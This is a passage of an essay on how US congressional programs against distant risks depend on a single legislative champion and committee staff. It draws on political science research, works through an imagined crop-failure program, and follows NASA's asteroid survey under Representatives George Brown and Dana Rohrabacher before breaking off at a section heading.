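# How far programs against long-horizon risks depend on individual legislators, and what this means for AI safety

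## How a legislator and committee staff create and keep a program

Much of the public work in the United States on asteroid impacts, climate change and the nuclear weapons of the former Soviet Union began with a few members of Congress and their committee staff. Whether a program against a distant risk survives the loss of the person who fought for it matters for AI safety, where legislatures have only recently begun to write laws and set up public bodies.

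A legislative champion, or patron, is a legislator who uses scarce time and influence to start or protect a program that few colleagues would press for. A long-horizon risk program is public work against a harm that is unlikely in any one year or lies decades away. Such a program can lose its champion when the member dies, retires or loses an election, but also when the member stays in Congress and no longer chairs a committee or belongs to the majority party. How much each loss harms the program depends on which powers the champion was using, and those differ between stages of the program's life.

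### From a first hearing to a renewed law

An imaginary program can illustrate the ordinary procedure for creating and keeping one. Suppose a representative worries that drought, crop disease or a volcanic eruption could ruin several of the world's large harvests in the same year. She wants the Department of Agriculture to store seed, test emergency crops and publish a plan.

The legislator starts with a hearing, a public session at which a committee questions witnesses. Only the committee's chair can call one. Under the House rules of 2018, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Chairs*, the chair chooses the witnesses, sets their speaking order and must announce the subject at least a week ahead. A representative who chairs the committee can therefore call a hearing on her own authority. Anyone else has to persuade the chair, who can stall the idea by never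 setting a date. A hearing creates no duty and provides no money, but committees planning for a new two-year Congress may look back at earlier hearings and at the studies they requested from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

The next step may be report language, which gives an agency instructions in the committee report that accompanies a bill. Each chamber has an Appropriations Committee, whose subcommittees draft the twelve regular spending bills and their reports. Any member may send a subcommittee requests for report language, usually in late winter or early spring (Aherne 2023, *Appropriations Report Language*). The harvest champion might ask for a sentence directing the department to study emergency crops. The subcommittee can accept the sentence, rewrite it or leave it out. When a member requests binding text in the bill, the subcommittee sometimes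 puts a version in the report instead. Report language is not law, but Congress generally expects agencies to comply. Members cannot amend the report on the floor, but they can amend the bill in a way that overrides it. When the two chambers settle the final bill, their negotiators write an explanatory statement. If that statement doesn't mention the study, the department is usually expected to follow the original instruction.

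This route takes a champion little effort, since it requires the goodwill of one subcommittee more than a majority of the House. The result is also easy to lose, because the sentence belongs to one year's report and can be left out of the next without a repeal.

An authorization, a law that creates a program or sets its duties without providing the money, is more durable. The champion introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The chair of the main committee decides whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, the chair must report it promptly and seek time on the House floor. Party leaders can also stall it at this stage. The Speaker decides which uncontroversial bills may use a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, while a contested bill normally needs a special rule from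 the Rules Committee. The Senate must also pass the bill, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Suppose the harvest bill becomes law and authorizes $20 million a year for five years.

The department still has no money to spend. That takes an appropriation, the yearly law that provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) explains that Congress may appropriate less than the authorized sum or nothing at all, even where the authorizing law names a minimum. An agency without money for an activity generally cannot shift funds to it from another account, and Congress can also forbid the agency to spend anything on the work. But a failure to appropriate enough money does not by itself repeal a legal obligation, a principle for which Saturno cites *United States v. Langston*, an 1886 Supreme Court decision. The harvest program could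 therefore keep its full list of duties while nobody carries them out.

Money may also arrive late. If Congress has not passed a regular spending bill by October 1, the start of the fiscal year, it can pass a continuing resolution, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes as temporary funding.

Once the department has money, the program needs oversight from someone in Congress who will ask whether the seed store exists and why the plan is late. The chair again has the most power to do this, through hearings and the oversight plan that each House committee must write every two years. A champion who is not a chair can write to the department or raise the matter when its officials testify. If nobody asks, an agency with more urgent business can neglect a small duty without ever deciding to end it.

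The authorization of appropriations expires after five years, and the committee can then reauthorize the program, change it or do nothing. Such expiry dates are fairly modern. Saturno reports an estimate, which the director of the Bureau of the Budget gave Congress in 1965, that about 95% of programs had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War. By the same estimate, almost a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal twenty years later. Committees used the dates to gain influence over agencies and spending, and to make themselves review programs more closely.

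A program can keep its funding even if Congress does not renew its authorization. The House has a rule against appropriations that lack a current authorization, and any member can invoke it on the floor to strike such an item from a spending bill. But the House can waive the rule in advance, and the Senate's version mainly restricts amendments by individual senators. If Congress appropriates the money anyway, the department can lawfully spend it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorizations that had expired before the beginning of 2026, and ties 512 of them to $494 billion in appropriations for that year. Its *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* lists 1,264 expired authorizations and ties 491 of them to $516 billion.

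An expired authorization is therefore poor evidence that a program has ended, but it is some evidence that the program is vulnerable. The office identified no money for 935 of the authorizations on the 2026 list, although it cautions that other appropriations may have been available. A harvest program with an expired authorization would rely each year on the appropriations subcommittee, and on a waiver to protect it from a single hostile member on the House floor.

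### What a chair can do that a ranking member cannot

The Congressional Research Service's *House Standing Committee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2024) defines the chair as the leader of the committee's majority and the ranking member as the representative of its minority. The two may have served together for decades and know the subject equally well, but their powers under the House rules of 2018 differed greatly, as this comparison from the Congressional Research Service shows.

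| Matter | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Sets subject and date, invites witnesses | Minority may call witnesses of its own |
| Bills | Schedules the markup and picks the text | May negotiate with the chair and offer amendments |
| Staff | Hires staff and decides how to organize them | Oversees minority staff, who by rule fill a third of up to 30 core posts |
| Committee budget | Usually drafts it | Bargains for a share |
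| House floor | Seeks time from party leaders, often manages the debate | May join the chair's request |

There is good evidence that chairing a committee matters more than sitting on it. In *The power of committee chairs*, Berry and Fowler describe two studies that compared the same members before and after a change of position. This method matters because ambitious members seek out important committees. In the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee obtained twice as much money for local projects as other senators, but senators about to join the committee were already obtaining as much as its members. A seat on the Agriculture Committee, or on the appropriations subcommittee for agriculture, did not increase farm spending in a member's district either. Chairs of appropriations subcommittees, however, gained a great deal within their subcommittee's field.

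Berry and Fowler's second study, *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018), used wider measures of influence: how far a member's bills advanced, how much campaign money the member attracted, and what clients paid lobbyists who had once worked for that member. The score for advancing bills was roughly flat before a member became chair, rose steeply afterwards and stayed high while the member held the post. Ordinary committee seats had small effects.

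Neither study covers programs against long-horizon risks, and the findings on local spending may not apply to a seed reserve, which brings little to any one district. The result on bills is more relevant. It suggests that a champion who loses her committee chair but stays in office loses most of the extra influence the chair gave her.

If the champion in the harvest case handed her chair to a colleague in the same party, she could still introduce bills, request report language and question officials, but she would generally need her successor's consent for a hearing or a markup. If her party lost the majority, every other friendly chair would lose the post too, including the one who wrote the department's spending bill. She might then become ranking member, with some staff and witnesses of her own but no control of the calendar. If she left Congress, even the yearly request for report language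 would stop unless another member took it up.

### What committee staff know, and who keeps it

Committee staff work for a committee, not for one member's office. A staff director manages them and is often close to the chair. Lawyers advise on law and procedure, and professional staff specialize in particular policies. In practice, committee staff draft the bill, find the witnesses and prepare the questions for the department. A member's own office can employ fewer such specialists. Roll Call's *Trump purge threat hangs over usual post-election staff shuffle* (2024) gives an average of eight Washington-based staff for a House member in 2023 and 25 for a senator in 2022, and these staff have to follow every subject the member votes on.

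Expertise also gives committees power. In *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry used interviews with congressional staff and data on every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. He found that committees could still shape legislation through specialized knowledge where the traditional procedures that favored them had eroded. An adviser who has followed the harvest program for ten years knows what the department promised and which objections came up last time. A new chair can retain that knowledge by keeping the adviser.

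However, much of it leaves with the member. Salisbury and Shepsle (1981), in *Congressional Staff Turnover and the Ties-That-Bind*, described the member of Congress as the manager of an enterprise, with a personnel system built around one person. Fong, Lowande and Rauh, in *Expertise acquisition in Congress*, found that when a member lost or retired, 30% of the staff still worked in Congress at the end of the following year, compared with 68% when the member had won.

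An office may start losing knowledge before its member leaves. Fong and colleagues matched employment records with attendance at voluntary training in oversight between 2011 and 2021. By their rough calculation, offices whose member would return for the next Congress sent 36% more staff than offices whose member was serving a final term. Their explanation is that skill in overseeing agencies is more useful inside Congress than to most outside employers, so people who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to acquire it. The gap was smaller when a staffer's party held the presidency and jobs in the executive branch might reward the skill. These figures cover only oversight training, and outside employers may have more use for knowledge of crop disease or nuclear materials.

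Committee staff have a better chance of outlasting a member, but only if the next chair wants them. When Jason Chaffetz took over the House oversight committee from Darrell Issa, a fellow Republican, Issa's 65 staff had to reapply, and The Daily Signal's *Change Up* reports that about 40% stayed. Staff fare worse when the majority changes. After Republicans won in 1994, the incoming Speaker, Newt Gingrich, told his colleagues to fill committee jobs with Republicans and not to rehire the Democrats, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Federal News Network's *Post-election exodus* (2010) cited a Politico estimate that as many as 1,800 Democratic staff, including those outside committees, would lose their jobs after that year's elections.

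Some expertise and records remain after a committee changes hands. The defeated party keeps a smaller minority staff, and some of its experts may return to the majority side after a later election. Committee records, unlike the chair's personal papers, belong to the House and go to the National Archives once the committee no longer needs them. A successor can read the old testimony there but is less likely to find out which promises the department made by telephone.

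### Four outcomes to record after a patron leaves

A program's duties can continue after its money ends, and its money can continue after its authorization expires, so recording only that "the program survived" leaves out too much. Suppose that, five years after its champion retires, the harvest program has a quarter of its former budget, no seed store and no hearings. It would still count as having survived. A fair comparison needs four separate entries for each case.

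The first is existence, meaning whether an agency still does the work, under the old name or a new one. If a reorganization moves the harvest staff to another office and they keep testing emergency crops, the program still exists. A program should not count as existing if its law remains in force but nobody does the work, though the law may make the program easier to revive.

Funding comes next, measured in constant dollars to remove the effect of inflation. The conversion multiplies each year's appropriation by the price index for a chosen base year and divides by the index for the year of the appropriation. If the harvest program received a flat $20 million a year while prices rose 3% a year, its budget after ten years would be worth 20 ÷ 1.03¹⁰, or about $14.9 million in first-year prices, a quarter less than at the start. The calculation should use appropriations because a program may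 never receive an authorized sum. A small program's appropriation can be hard to find, since spending laws often give an agency one lump sum for many purposes, but the tables and allocations in committee reports sometimes show the amount.

The reach of the mandate is what the agency has to do. Congress might cut the harvest program back so that the agency only has to publish a plan, or extend it from wheat to fisheries. Congress can change the mandate without changing the budget, and a program with new duties and the same money has less to spend on each one.

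The last entry, attention in hearings, is the hardest to interpret. Counting hearings has a solid precedent in Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021), who used data on close to 22,000 committee hearings from 1971 to 2010 to study how Congress gathers information. They found that the quality of that information had fallen quickly in some policy areas and much less in others, so a count is more useful with a note of who testified and on what. Even then, a program may get no hearings either because everyone has forgotten it or because it runs well and has no enemies. Comparing the count with the budget helps to distinguish these cases, but a fall in both after a patron leaves does not prove that the departure caused it, because the election that removed the patron may also have changed the majority.

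## Why long-horizon risk programs come to depend on one patron

A program depends on one member of Congress when the other 534 voting members have not involved themselves in it. Political scientists have explained this in two largely separate bodies of work, one on how subjects reach the government's agenda and one on why some laws last and others fail after enactment.

### Policy entrepreneurs and windows

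The standard work on agendas is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984. Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers in health and transportation during the late 1970s. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, run at the same time, largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a change in a statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone in power wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of officeholder and shifts in public mood. Even a small change can set this stream in motion. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) gives the example of a newly appointed judge.

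When the streams meet, a proposal has a real chance for a short time. Kingdon called this period a policy window. A policy entrepreneur invests time and reputation in joining a problem, a solution and a political opening. In Kingdon's account, successful ones have some claim to a hearing, good connections or skill in negotiation, and above all persistence. A committee chair has a claim to a hearing because of the post. Brookings distinguishes visible entrepreneurs, such as advocates and lobbyists, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. In the imaginary harvest program, the representative is the visible entrepreneur, who makes the case in public, and her committee's adviser is the hidden one, who keeps a draft bill ready.

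Kingdon rated policy entrepreneurs as very or somewhat important in 15 of 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. The ratings rest on his own judgment, the entrepreneurs were not all legislators, and the cases come from two fields of policy. Kingdon also studied how subjects rose or failed to rise on the agenda, and did not follow the resulting programs to find out what happened when the entrepreneur left.

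Persistence is valuable because problems compete for governments' attention. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that governments could take up an almost unlimited number of problems and solutions but consider very few of either. Long-horizon risks are at a particular disadvantage because the disasters that would create an opportunity for policy change are rare. A legislator who champions a program against harvest failure may wait decades for a crop failure large enough to alarm her colleagues.

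Some windows open on a schedule, however, and Kingdon counted the renewal of an expiring program among them. The five-year authorization in the harvest example creates such a window even if nothing has gone wrong with the world's crops. Somebody still has to put forward a bill, so the program needs an entrepreneur again every five years.

### Benefits that are spread thin and arrive late

Few legislators have a reason to champion programs against long-horizon risks. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which he edited, James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A policy that benefits a few people at a small cost to everyone tends to pass, because the beneficiaries organize. When the costs fall on a few people and everyone benefits a little, the opponents organize while the beneficiaries hardly notice. Wilson called this second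 case entrepreneurial politics, because such a policy usually needs a skilled advocate to act for people who have not organized themselves. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars is an example.

A seed reserve funded by general taxes spreads both its costs and its benefits across the public, so the main threat to it is neglect. If Congress instead required grain traders to hold emergency stocks at their own expense, the program's champion would also face organized opponents.

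Some invented numbers show how weak the incentive can be. Suppose that each year there is a 1-in-200 chance of a crisis in which the harvest program would prevent $50 billion in losses. Its expected benefit is then $250 million a year, more than twelve times its $20 million budget, but only about 74 cents a year for each of roughly 340 million residents. The chance that the crisis falls within a representative's two-year term is about 1%, so a member who supports the program will almost certainly face the voters before it has prevented any losses.

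In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew argued that members of Congress who want to win reelection look for benefits they can believably claim credit for, such as a grant to a local project. It is hard to claim credit for preventing a famine.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, 2009) compared county-level votes in presidential elections with federal disaster spending. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief payments after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. The study covers familiar disasters such as floods and storms. Voters seem unlikely to pay more attention to a risk that nobody alive has experienced, but the study did not test that.

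Delays of only a few years can cause trouble too. On a Niskanen Center podcast, Brown University political scientist Eric Patashnik said the Affordable Care Act of 2010 had a difficult start partly because people could see its costs at once, while some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. That law still had millions of future beneficiaries, whereas a program against a once-in-two-centuries crop failure may never have one who knows they benefited.

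A legislator who champions a long-horizon risk program even though it wins no votes probably has an unusual reason, perhaps a scientific background, a friendship with an expert or a safe seat. Her successor will represent many of the same voters but has no particular reason to share her interest.

### What a later majority can undo

A program can also lose its supporters all at once. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described this problem in a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*. The members who pass a law make a bargain with one another and with outside groups, and that bargain can fail in two ways. Officials may carry out the law as they prefer, which political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Or a majority with different preferences may replace the one that enacted the program and change its prospects, which is called coalition drift.

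Horn and Shepsle argued that protection against one kind of drift tends to increase exposure to the other. If the harvest champion insists on yearly budgets, frequent hearings and close supervision by her committee, the Department of Agriculture cannot easily neglect the seed store. But the next chair inherits those controls and can use them to shut the store. If she instead gives the program to an independent board with ten years of funding, a hostile successor can do less harm, but she can also do less to correct the board if it wastes the money.

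Terry Moe reached a related conclusion in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, also published in 1989. People who hold public authority know that their opponents may later replace them, which Moe called political uncertainty. They therefore try to protect a new agency with detailed rules and distance from politicians, even though this limits their own control. Opponents with enough votes to demand concessions use those concessions to weaken the agency. Moe examined the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that these compromises had produced structures badly suited to the agencies' work.

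All three of Moe's agencies regulated industries with an interest in weakening them. A seed reserve has no comparable opponents, but it also has few supporters. If its coalition is one committee chair and two colleagues, a single retirement can change that coalition as much as an election changes a larger one. The reserve's end may also attract little notice, because a committee can hold its budget flat while prices rise, without voting to abolish it.

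Support from both parties appears to help programs last. On the Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik described research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead which found that Congress was more likely to repeal laws passed with the votes of only one party, even when the total number of supporters was the same. A small program may escape partisan anger because neither party noticed it, but that protects it less than support from both would.

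### Groups that would lose by repeal

Patashnik argues that reforms are more likely to last when, after enactment, they create groups with a stake in keeping them, a process political scientists call policy feedback. Consumers or firms make investments that would be costly to reverse, while opponents become divided or lose the institutions that gave them influence. Later politicians may then find it unattractive to end the policy even if they dislike it. Because these groups take time to form, a program is most vulnerable in its first decade.

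The 2008 book *Reforms at Risk* contrasts two reforms that both promised small benefits to many people. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and the airlines rebuilt their networks around the new rules. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks, but Congress added new ones over the following years because the reform left nothing in place to stop it.

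The Affordable Care Act shows the same difference within one law. Governors, insurers and hospitals, as well as patients, supported Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Economists had high hopes for two cost controls, a tax on expensive health plans and an independent payment board, but Congress repealed both. These measures resemble a long-horizon risk program more than Medicaid does, because slower growth in health spending would have benefited nearly everyone a little.

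A risk program can create some supporters of this kind, though not among the people it protects. The harvest program would have employees, a town that hosts the seed store and growers with contracts to renew the stock. At $200,000 per job, $20 million pays for about 100 people, so perhaps two or three representatives would see a local interest in the program. They would be far short of a House majority, but could be enough to secure the yearly money if one of them chaired the right appropriations subcommittee. Berry and Fowler found that these chairs have real influence over spending. Patashnik also says that, other things being equal, larger programs last longer than very small ones.

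People who use a by-product of the program may be better allies than its contractors. If plant breeders use the seed collection every season, they benefit even if no catastrophe occurs. State officials might come to rely on the crop forecasts. If a program imposes regulations, firms that have already paid to comply may oppose repeal because it would help cheaper competitors.

Each of these groups would defend the part of the program it uses, which may not be the part that reduces the risk. A contractor loses nothing if the stored seed is the wrong variety for a volcanic winter. Plant breeders might prefer a collection of commercially interesting crops to a reserve of hardy ones. Policy feedback could thus keep the harvest program well funded even as it stopped serving its original purpose, unless someone in Congress or the department still cared about that purpose.

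### Four kinds of dependence

A patron may supply a program with attention, legal authority, money and knowledge. The program can be at risk of losing some of these but not others.

A program depends on one legislator for attention if nobody else would call a hearing or write to the department about a late plan. Losing her attention affects the program almost at once, because officials notice within weeks that the letters have stopped. A duty to publish results every year, or an outside group that reads them, reduces this dependence.

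A program that relies on report language for its legal authority needs its patron's help every spring, while a program whose duties are set by a standing statute may keep them for decades after everyone who voted for them has left office.

A program such as a seed store depends most on its patron in Congress for money when Congress adds funds each year that the department did not request. The patron then has to win the same argument every year, and the program could lose the money in the first spending bill written without her. If the president's budget already includes the program, she only has to prevent a cut.

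When a patron leaves Congress, the hardest loss to notice is her knowledge of the program. She and her staff may be the only people there who remember why the law specifies three storage sites instead of one. Many of her staff leave soon after she does, but the loss of their knowledge may cause no trouble until the program comes up for renewal and the department proposes to close two of the sites.

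A champion's change of post affects these four jobs unequally. If she loses her committee chair, she keeps her knowledge but loses most of her control over attention and new law. If she also sits on the appropriations subcommittee, the program's funding may be as safe as before. Asking who else would do each job without prompting is therefore a more useful way to judge how exposed a program is than asking whether it has a champion.

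### The chance that a patron is still in office

Even a patron who is unlikely to leave Congress in any given year will probably leave during a long program. Suppose she has an 8% chance of leaving each year, for whatever reason. The chance that she remains after ten years is 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. A program designed to last fifty years would have about a 1.5% chance of keeping its first patron throughout.

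Having more patrons makes a program more likely to keep at least one. If two patrons each have a 43% chance of remaining after ten years, and their departures are independent, the chance that both have left is 0.57 × 0.57, or about 32%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 68%. With three patrons, it is about 82%.

House turnover is close enough to 8% a year for the example to be realistic. Representatives face election every two years, or five times in ten years. New members won a little over 60 of the 435 seats in 2024, about 14%, and 86 seats in 1994, about 20%. The table applies each rate to all five elections.

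| Chance of leaving | One patron remains after ten years | At least one of two remains | At least one of three remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% a year | 43% | 68% | 82% |
| 14% at each election, as in 2024 | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 20% at each election, as in 1994 | 33% | 55% | 70% |

These are averages for all members. A senior champion in a safe district is less likely than most to lose an election but, depending on her age, more likely to retire or die.

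The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because a wave election can remove several patrons from one party on the same day. In 1994, 34 sitting House Democrats lost in the general election and no sitting Republican did. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a wave removes every patron from one party at some point in the decade, and each patron's overall chance of remaining is still 43%, so that only the timing of departures changes. Two patrons from that party now give a 62% chance that at least one remains, instead of 68%, and three give 69% instead of 82%. The chance can't exceed 75%, no matter how many patrons the program recruits from that party.

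Patrons from different parties avoid most of this problem. If each party has the same 25% risk of a wave against it in the decade, and only one party can suffer one, a program with one Democratic and one Republican patron has a 70% chance of keeping at least one of them. That is slightly better than with three patrons from the same party. But waves against both parties can occur within a few years of each other, as they did in 2006 and 2010. If the two waves are independent, the figure returns to 68%.

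Legislators also keep their seats more easily than their committee chairmanships. Chairs come from the majority party, and control of the House changed at five of the 16 elections from 1994 to 2024. At that rate, a majority has about a 15% chance of surviving five elections in a row. House Republicans also normally limit their committee leaders to six years. But the rate depends heavily on the period. Democrats held the House continuously from 1955 to 1995, so a program founded in those decades could rely on a friendly chair for far longer than one founded now.

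### Whether champions are causes or symptoms

The calculation assumes that losing a patron matters, but there is a serious case that it often does not. On this view, events and public concern produce champions. After a bad harvest, many members would like to lead on food security, and the one who does is the first or the best placed. If she leaves while people are still worried, somebody else will take her place, and once they stop worrying, the program will decline even if she stays. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs described how people become alarmed about a problem, learn what a solution would cost, and gradually lose interest although the problem remains.

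Kingdon gave this view some support. He compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* takes as a sign that the environment matters more than what the entrepreneur does. In the large American system he studied, different people worked in each stream and nobody was powerful enough to bring the streams together. Brookings, by contrast, lists entrepreneurs among the forces that can open a window from within.

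Kingdon's 15 cases out of 23 cannot establish whether entrepreneurs cause policies to pass. If every promising policy window attracts ambitious people, a researcher will find an active entrepreneur in most successful cases, even where the policy would have passed without that person. A better test would compare similar windows with and without an entrepreneur, or follow a program before and after its patron left.

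Whether a program comes to depend on one patron may depend on the size of its political arena. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, describes entrepreneurs in large systems as surfers, who ride conditions they don't control, but suggests that in small systems they may be able to change those conditions. National climate policy is a large arena, with thousands of participants and many potential leaders. A $20 million seed program within the same federal government may involve only one subcommittee, one office in the department and a few dozen experts. One persistent legislator can change much more in an arena that small, and fewer people are ready to replace her.

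If a program's hearings and funding depend on its patron, hearings should become less frequent soon after the patron leaves, and funding should fall within the next few budgets, even if the hazard, public concern and the majority party stay the same. The drop should be steepest for programs that have no contractors, no users and no other legislator who understands them. A new patron may eventually appear, but only by luck or after another disaster.

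If champions emerge because concern about a risk is high, another member should take over the hearings and funding requests within a Congress or two after the patron leaves, as long as concern stays high. Any decline should come after concern fades, and could begin while the original patron is still in office. If coalition drift is the cause, the program should weaken when its opponents gain the majority, whether or not the patron keeps her seat.

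## Asteroid surveys, George Brown and Dana Rohrabacher

NASA's search for asteroids that might hit the Earth had two well-known patrons in the House of Representatives: George Brown, a Democrat who died in 1999, and Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican who lost his seat in 2018. The search has outlasted both of them, so it offers some evidence of what a patron contributes and what parts of a program continue without one.

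Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits pass close to Earth's. If one wider than a kilometer hit Earth, it could throw up enough dust to destroy crops worldwide. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, the 1992 report that led to the present program, estimated that such an object strikes between once and several times in a million years. Astronomers can calculate most of these orbits far ahead, so finding a dangerous asteroid would usually leave decades to deflect it. NASA therefore expected a thorough catalog to make it possible to reduce the hazard by at least 75%.

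George Brown, a California Democrat, entered the House after the 1962 election and chaired its science committee from 1991 to 1995. He had a degree in physics and often described himself as a scientist. He was interested in other distant dangers besides asteroids. Powledge noted in *Rep. Brown*, an interview from the 1980s, that Brown had helped lead a successful drive for a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons tests. Brown also supported physicists who refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defense program, and he feared that military work would crowd out NASA's research.

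### The first request dates from 1990

On March 23, 1989, an asteroid called 1989 FC passed about 430,000 miles from Earth, and astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach. In *Dealing with the Threat of an Asteroid Striking the Earth* (1990), the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society for aerospace engineers, put the object's diameter at between a fifth and a half of a mile and warned that an impact of that size could cause an unprecedented disaster. According to NASA, the institute then brought its recommendations to the House science committee.

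The committee responded in its report on a NASA authorization bill by directing the agency to hold two workshops, one to design a much faster search for asteroids and one to study how to deflect or destroy them.

Documents from the time show that the request was made on September 26, 1990. The 1992 report quotes it under that date, and *Space Sciences*, an entry in the index to the Congressional Record, shows that the committee filed its report on the bill, H.R. 5649, the same day. Later accounts disagree about the date. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, dated the request to 1991 and credited Brown's leadership. David Morrison is a credible source because he was the NASA astronomer who edited the 1992 report, but he may have given the year of the workshop on detection, which met in 1991. The House Committee on Science and Technology (2007) also traced its involvement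 to the early 1990s, under Brown as chairman.

Brown became chair in January 1991, after the first request, so he could not have used the chair's powers to make it. He may still have pressed for it as a senior member. Report language is normally unsigned, and none of NASA, Morrison or the committee names the staff who drafted this passage.

The request also had less legal force than Morrison's notice suggests, though NASA still held the workshops. Morrison describes the request as enacted, but the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), which became law that November, began as a different bill, S. 2287.

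The detection workshop's 24 participants, from four continents, proposed a network of six telescopes with mirrors about 2.5 meters wide. Landis, Johnson and Fast, in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, put the expected cost at about $50 million for equipment and $10 million to $15 million a year for operations. The network would have shortened a nearly complete census of large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years, but it was never built. The workshop on interception met at the Los Alamos National Laboratory in January 1992.

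Brown, by now chairman, opened a hearing on the two studies in March 1993. He acknowledged that an asteroid had never killed anyone's constituents and that members might be skeptical, but he justified the hearing by saying that congressional oversight could push the administration to act. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled very little support outside the committee at that time. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, wrote that a previous head of space science at NASA had deliberately played the subject down. In 1993 the search thus depended for attention on a single committee, which did not control NASA's yearly budget.

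### A comet, a plan and a change of majority

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark clouds about as large as the Earth. That same month the science committee approved a new instruction to NASA to catalog within ten years, "to the extent practicable", all comets and asteroids larger than a kilometer that crossed the Earth's orbit. The committee also wanted a plan for doing so. It could act this quickly because it could draw on two earlier studies and a hearing. This is close to Kingdon's account of how a proposal waits for a policy window to open.

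NASA assigned the plan to a group under Eugene Shoemaker, a geologist and one of the comet's discoverers. In *The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues estimated that there were about 2,000 near-Earth objects larger than a kilometer and that astronomers had found only 7% of them. They put the chance of an undiscovered one hitting the Earth within an average American's lifetime at about one in a thousand.

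Electronic cameras had improved since 1992, so the group could propose a cheaper search than the six-telescope network. It asked for $24 million over five years, then about $3.5 million a year. NASA was spending about $1 million a year. At that rate, the group expected astronomers to find a quarter of the large objects in ten years and to reach 90% around the middle of the 21st century.

Brown had lost the committee chairmanship by then, because Republicans took control of the House in January 1995, but he stayed on the committee as its senior Democrat. If the search had depended on his power to call hearings, it should have faltered after he lost the chairmanship.

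Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on space, called the next hearing, held on May 21, 1998. According to a NASA memo on the session, *Asteroids* (1998), he began by praising Brown's long record of pushing the executive branch on the subject. He then scolded NASA for failing to fund the search at the level Shoemaker's group had recommended, although it could find $50 million for the vice president's project to transmit pictures of the Earth.

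Rohrabacher had his own reasons to care about asteroids, citing national security and the prospect of mining them for metals. He also suggested that money might do more good if spent on asteroids than on Mission to Planet Earth, NASA's $1.4 billion Earth-observation program, and he used other hearings to dispute climate science. SpaceRef later described asteroids as a concern of his for more or less his whole time in Congress. The election that ended Brown's chairmanship put Rohrabacher in charge of the relevant subcommittee, so Brown did not have to find and train a successor.

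Carl Pilcher, NASA's witness, told the subcommittee that the agency had doubled the budget to $3 million and would keep it at least that high. That was about 38% below the yearly average of $4.8 million in Shoemaker's plan. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, who had served in Shoemaker's group, testified that funding was between a third and a half too low. Ralph Hall, a Texas Democrat, said the hearing would be a waste of time unless it led to action, and he and Rohrabacher asked every witness for a two-page plan. Clark Chapman, another witness, submitted a plan on June 9.

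### Where the 90% goal came from

NASA's best-known target in these years was to find 90% of near-Earth objects larger than a kilometer within ten years. Official accounts disagree about who set it. Landis and colleagues, all NASA staff, write that Congress set it in 1998. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) also calls it a congressional mandate. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) attributes it to legislation of 1995. Morrison's notice of Brown's death credits the committee with the 90% figure, but the 1994 text he reprints does not contain it.

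That text covered all large objects "to the extent practicable". It was an amendment to the House version of a NASA authorization bill, so it expressed only the House's wishes. Shoemaker's group introduced percentages when it worked out what a search could achieve. It promised 60% to 70% of the large objects within a decade and more than 90% five years later, or 90% within the decade if the Air Force and other countries helped. In 1998 Pilcher testified that NASA was committed to reaching 90% in a decade and had included the goal in its strategic plan.

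The charter for a 2002 hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), fits this order of events. It describes a 1994 request from Congress that led to a strategy with a 2008 deadline. NASA probably adopted the 90% goal in response to pressure from a House committee.

NASA reached the goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. Its own small budget was only part of the reason it came so close to the deadline. The Air Force also supplied telescopes for two of the main searches, and astronomers lowered their estimate of how many large objects existed. By 2002 they had found more than 600, which was over 60% of the 1,000 they then believed existed but only about 30% of Shoemaker's estimate of 2,000.

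### After Brown's death

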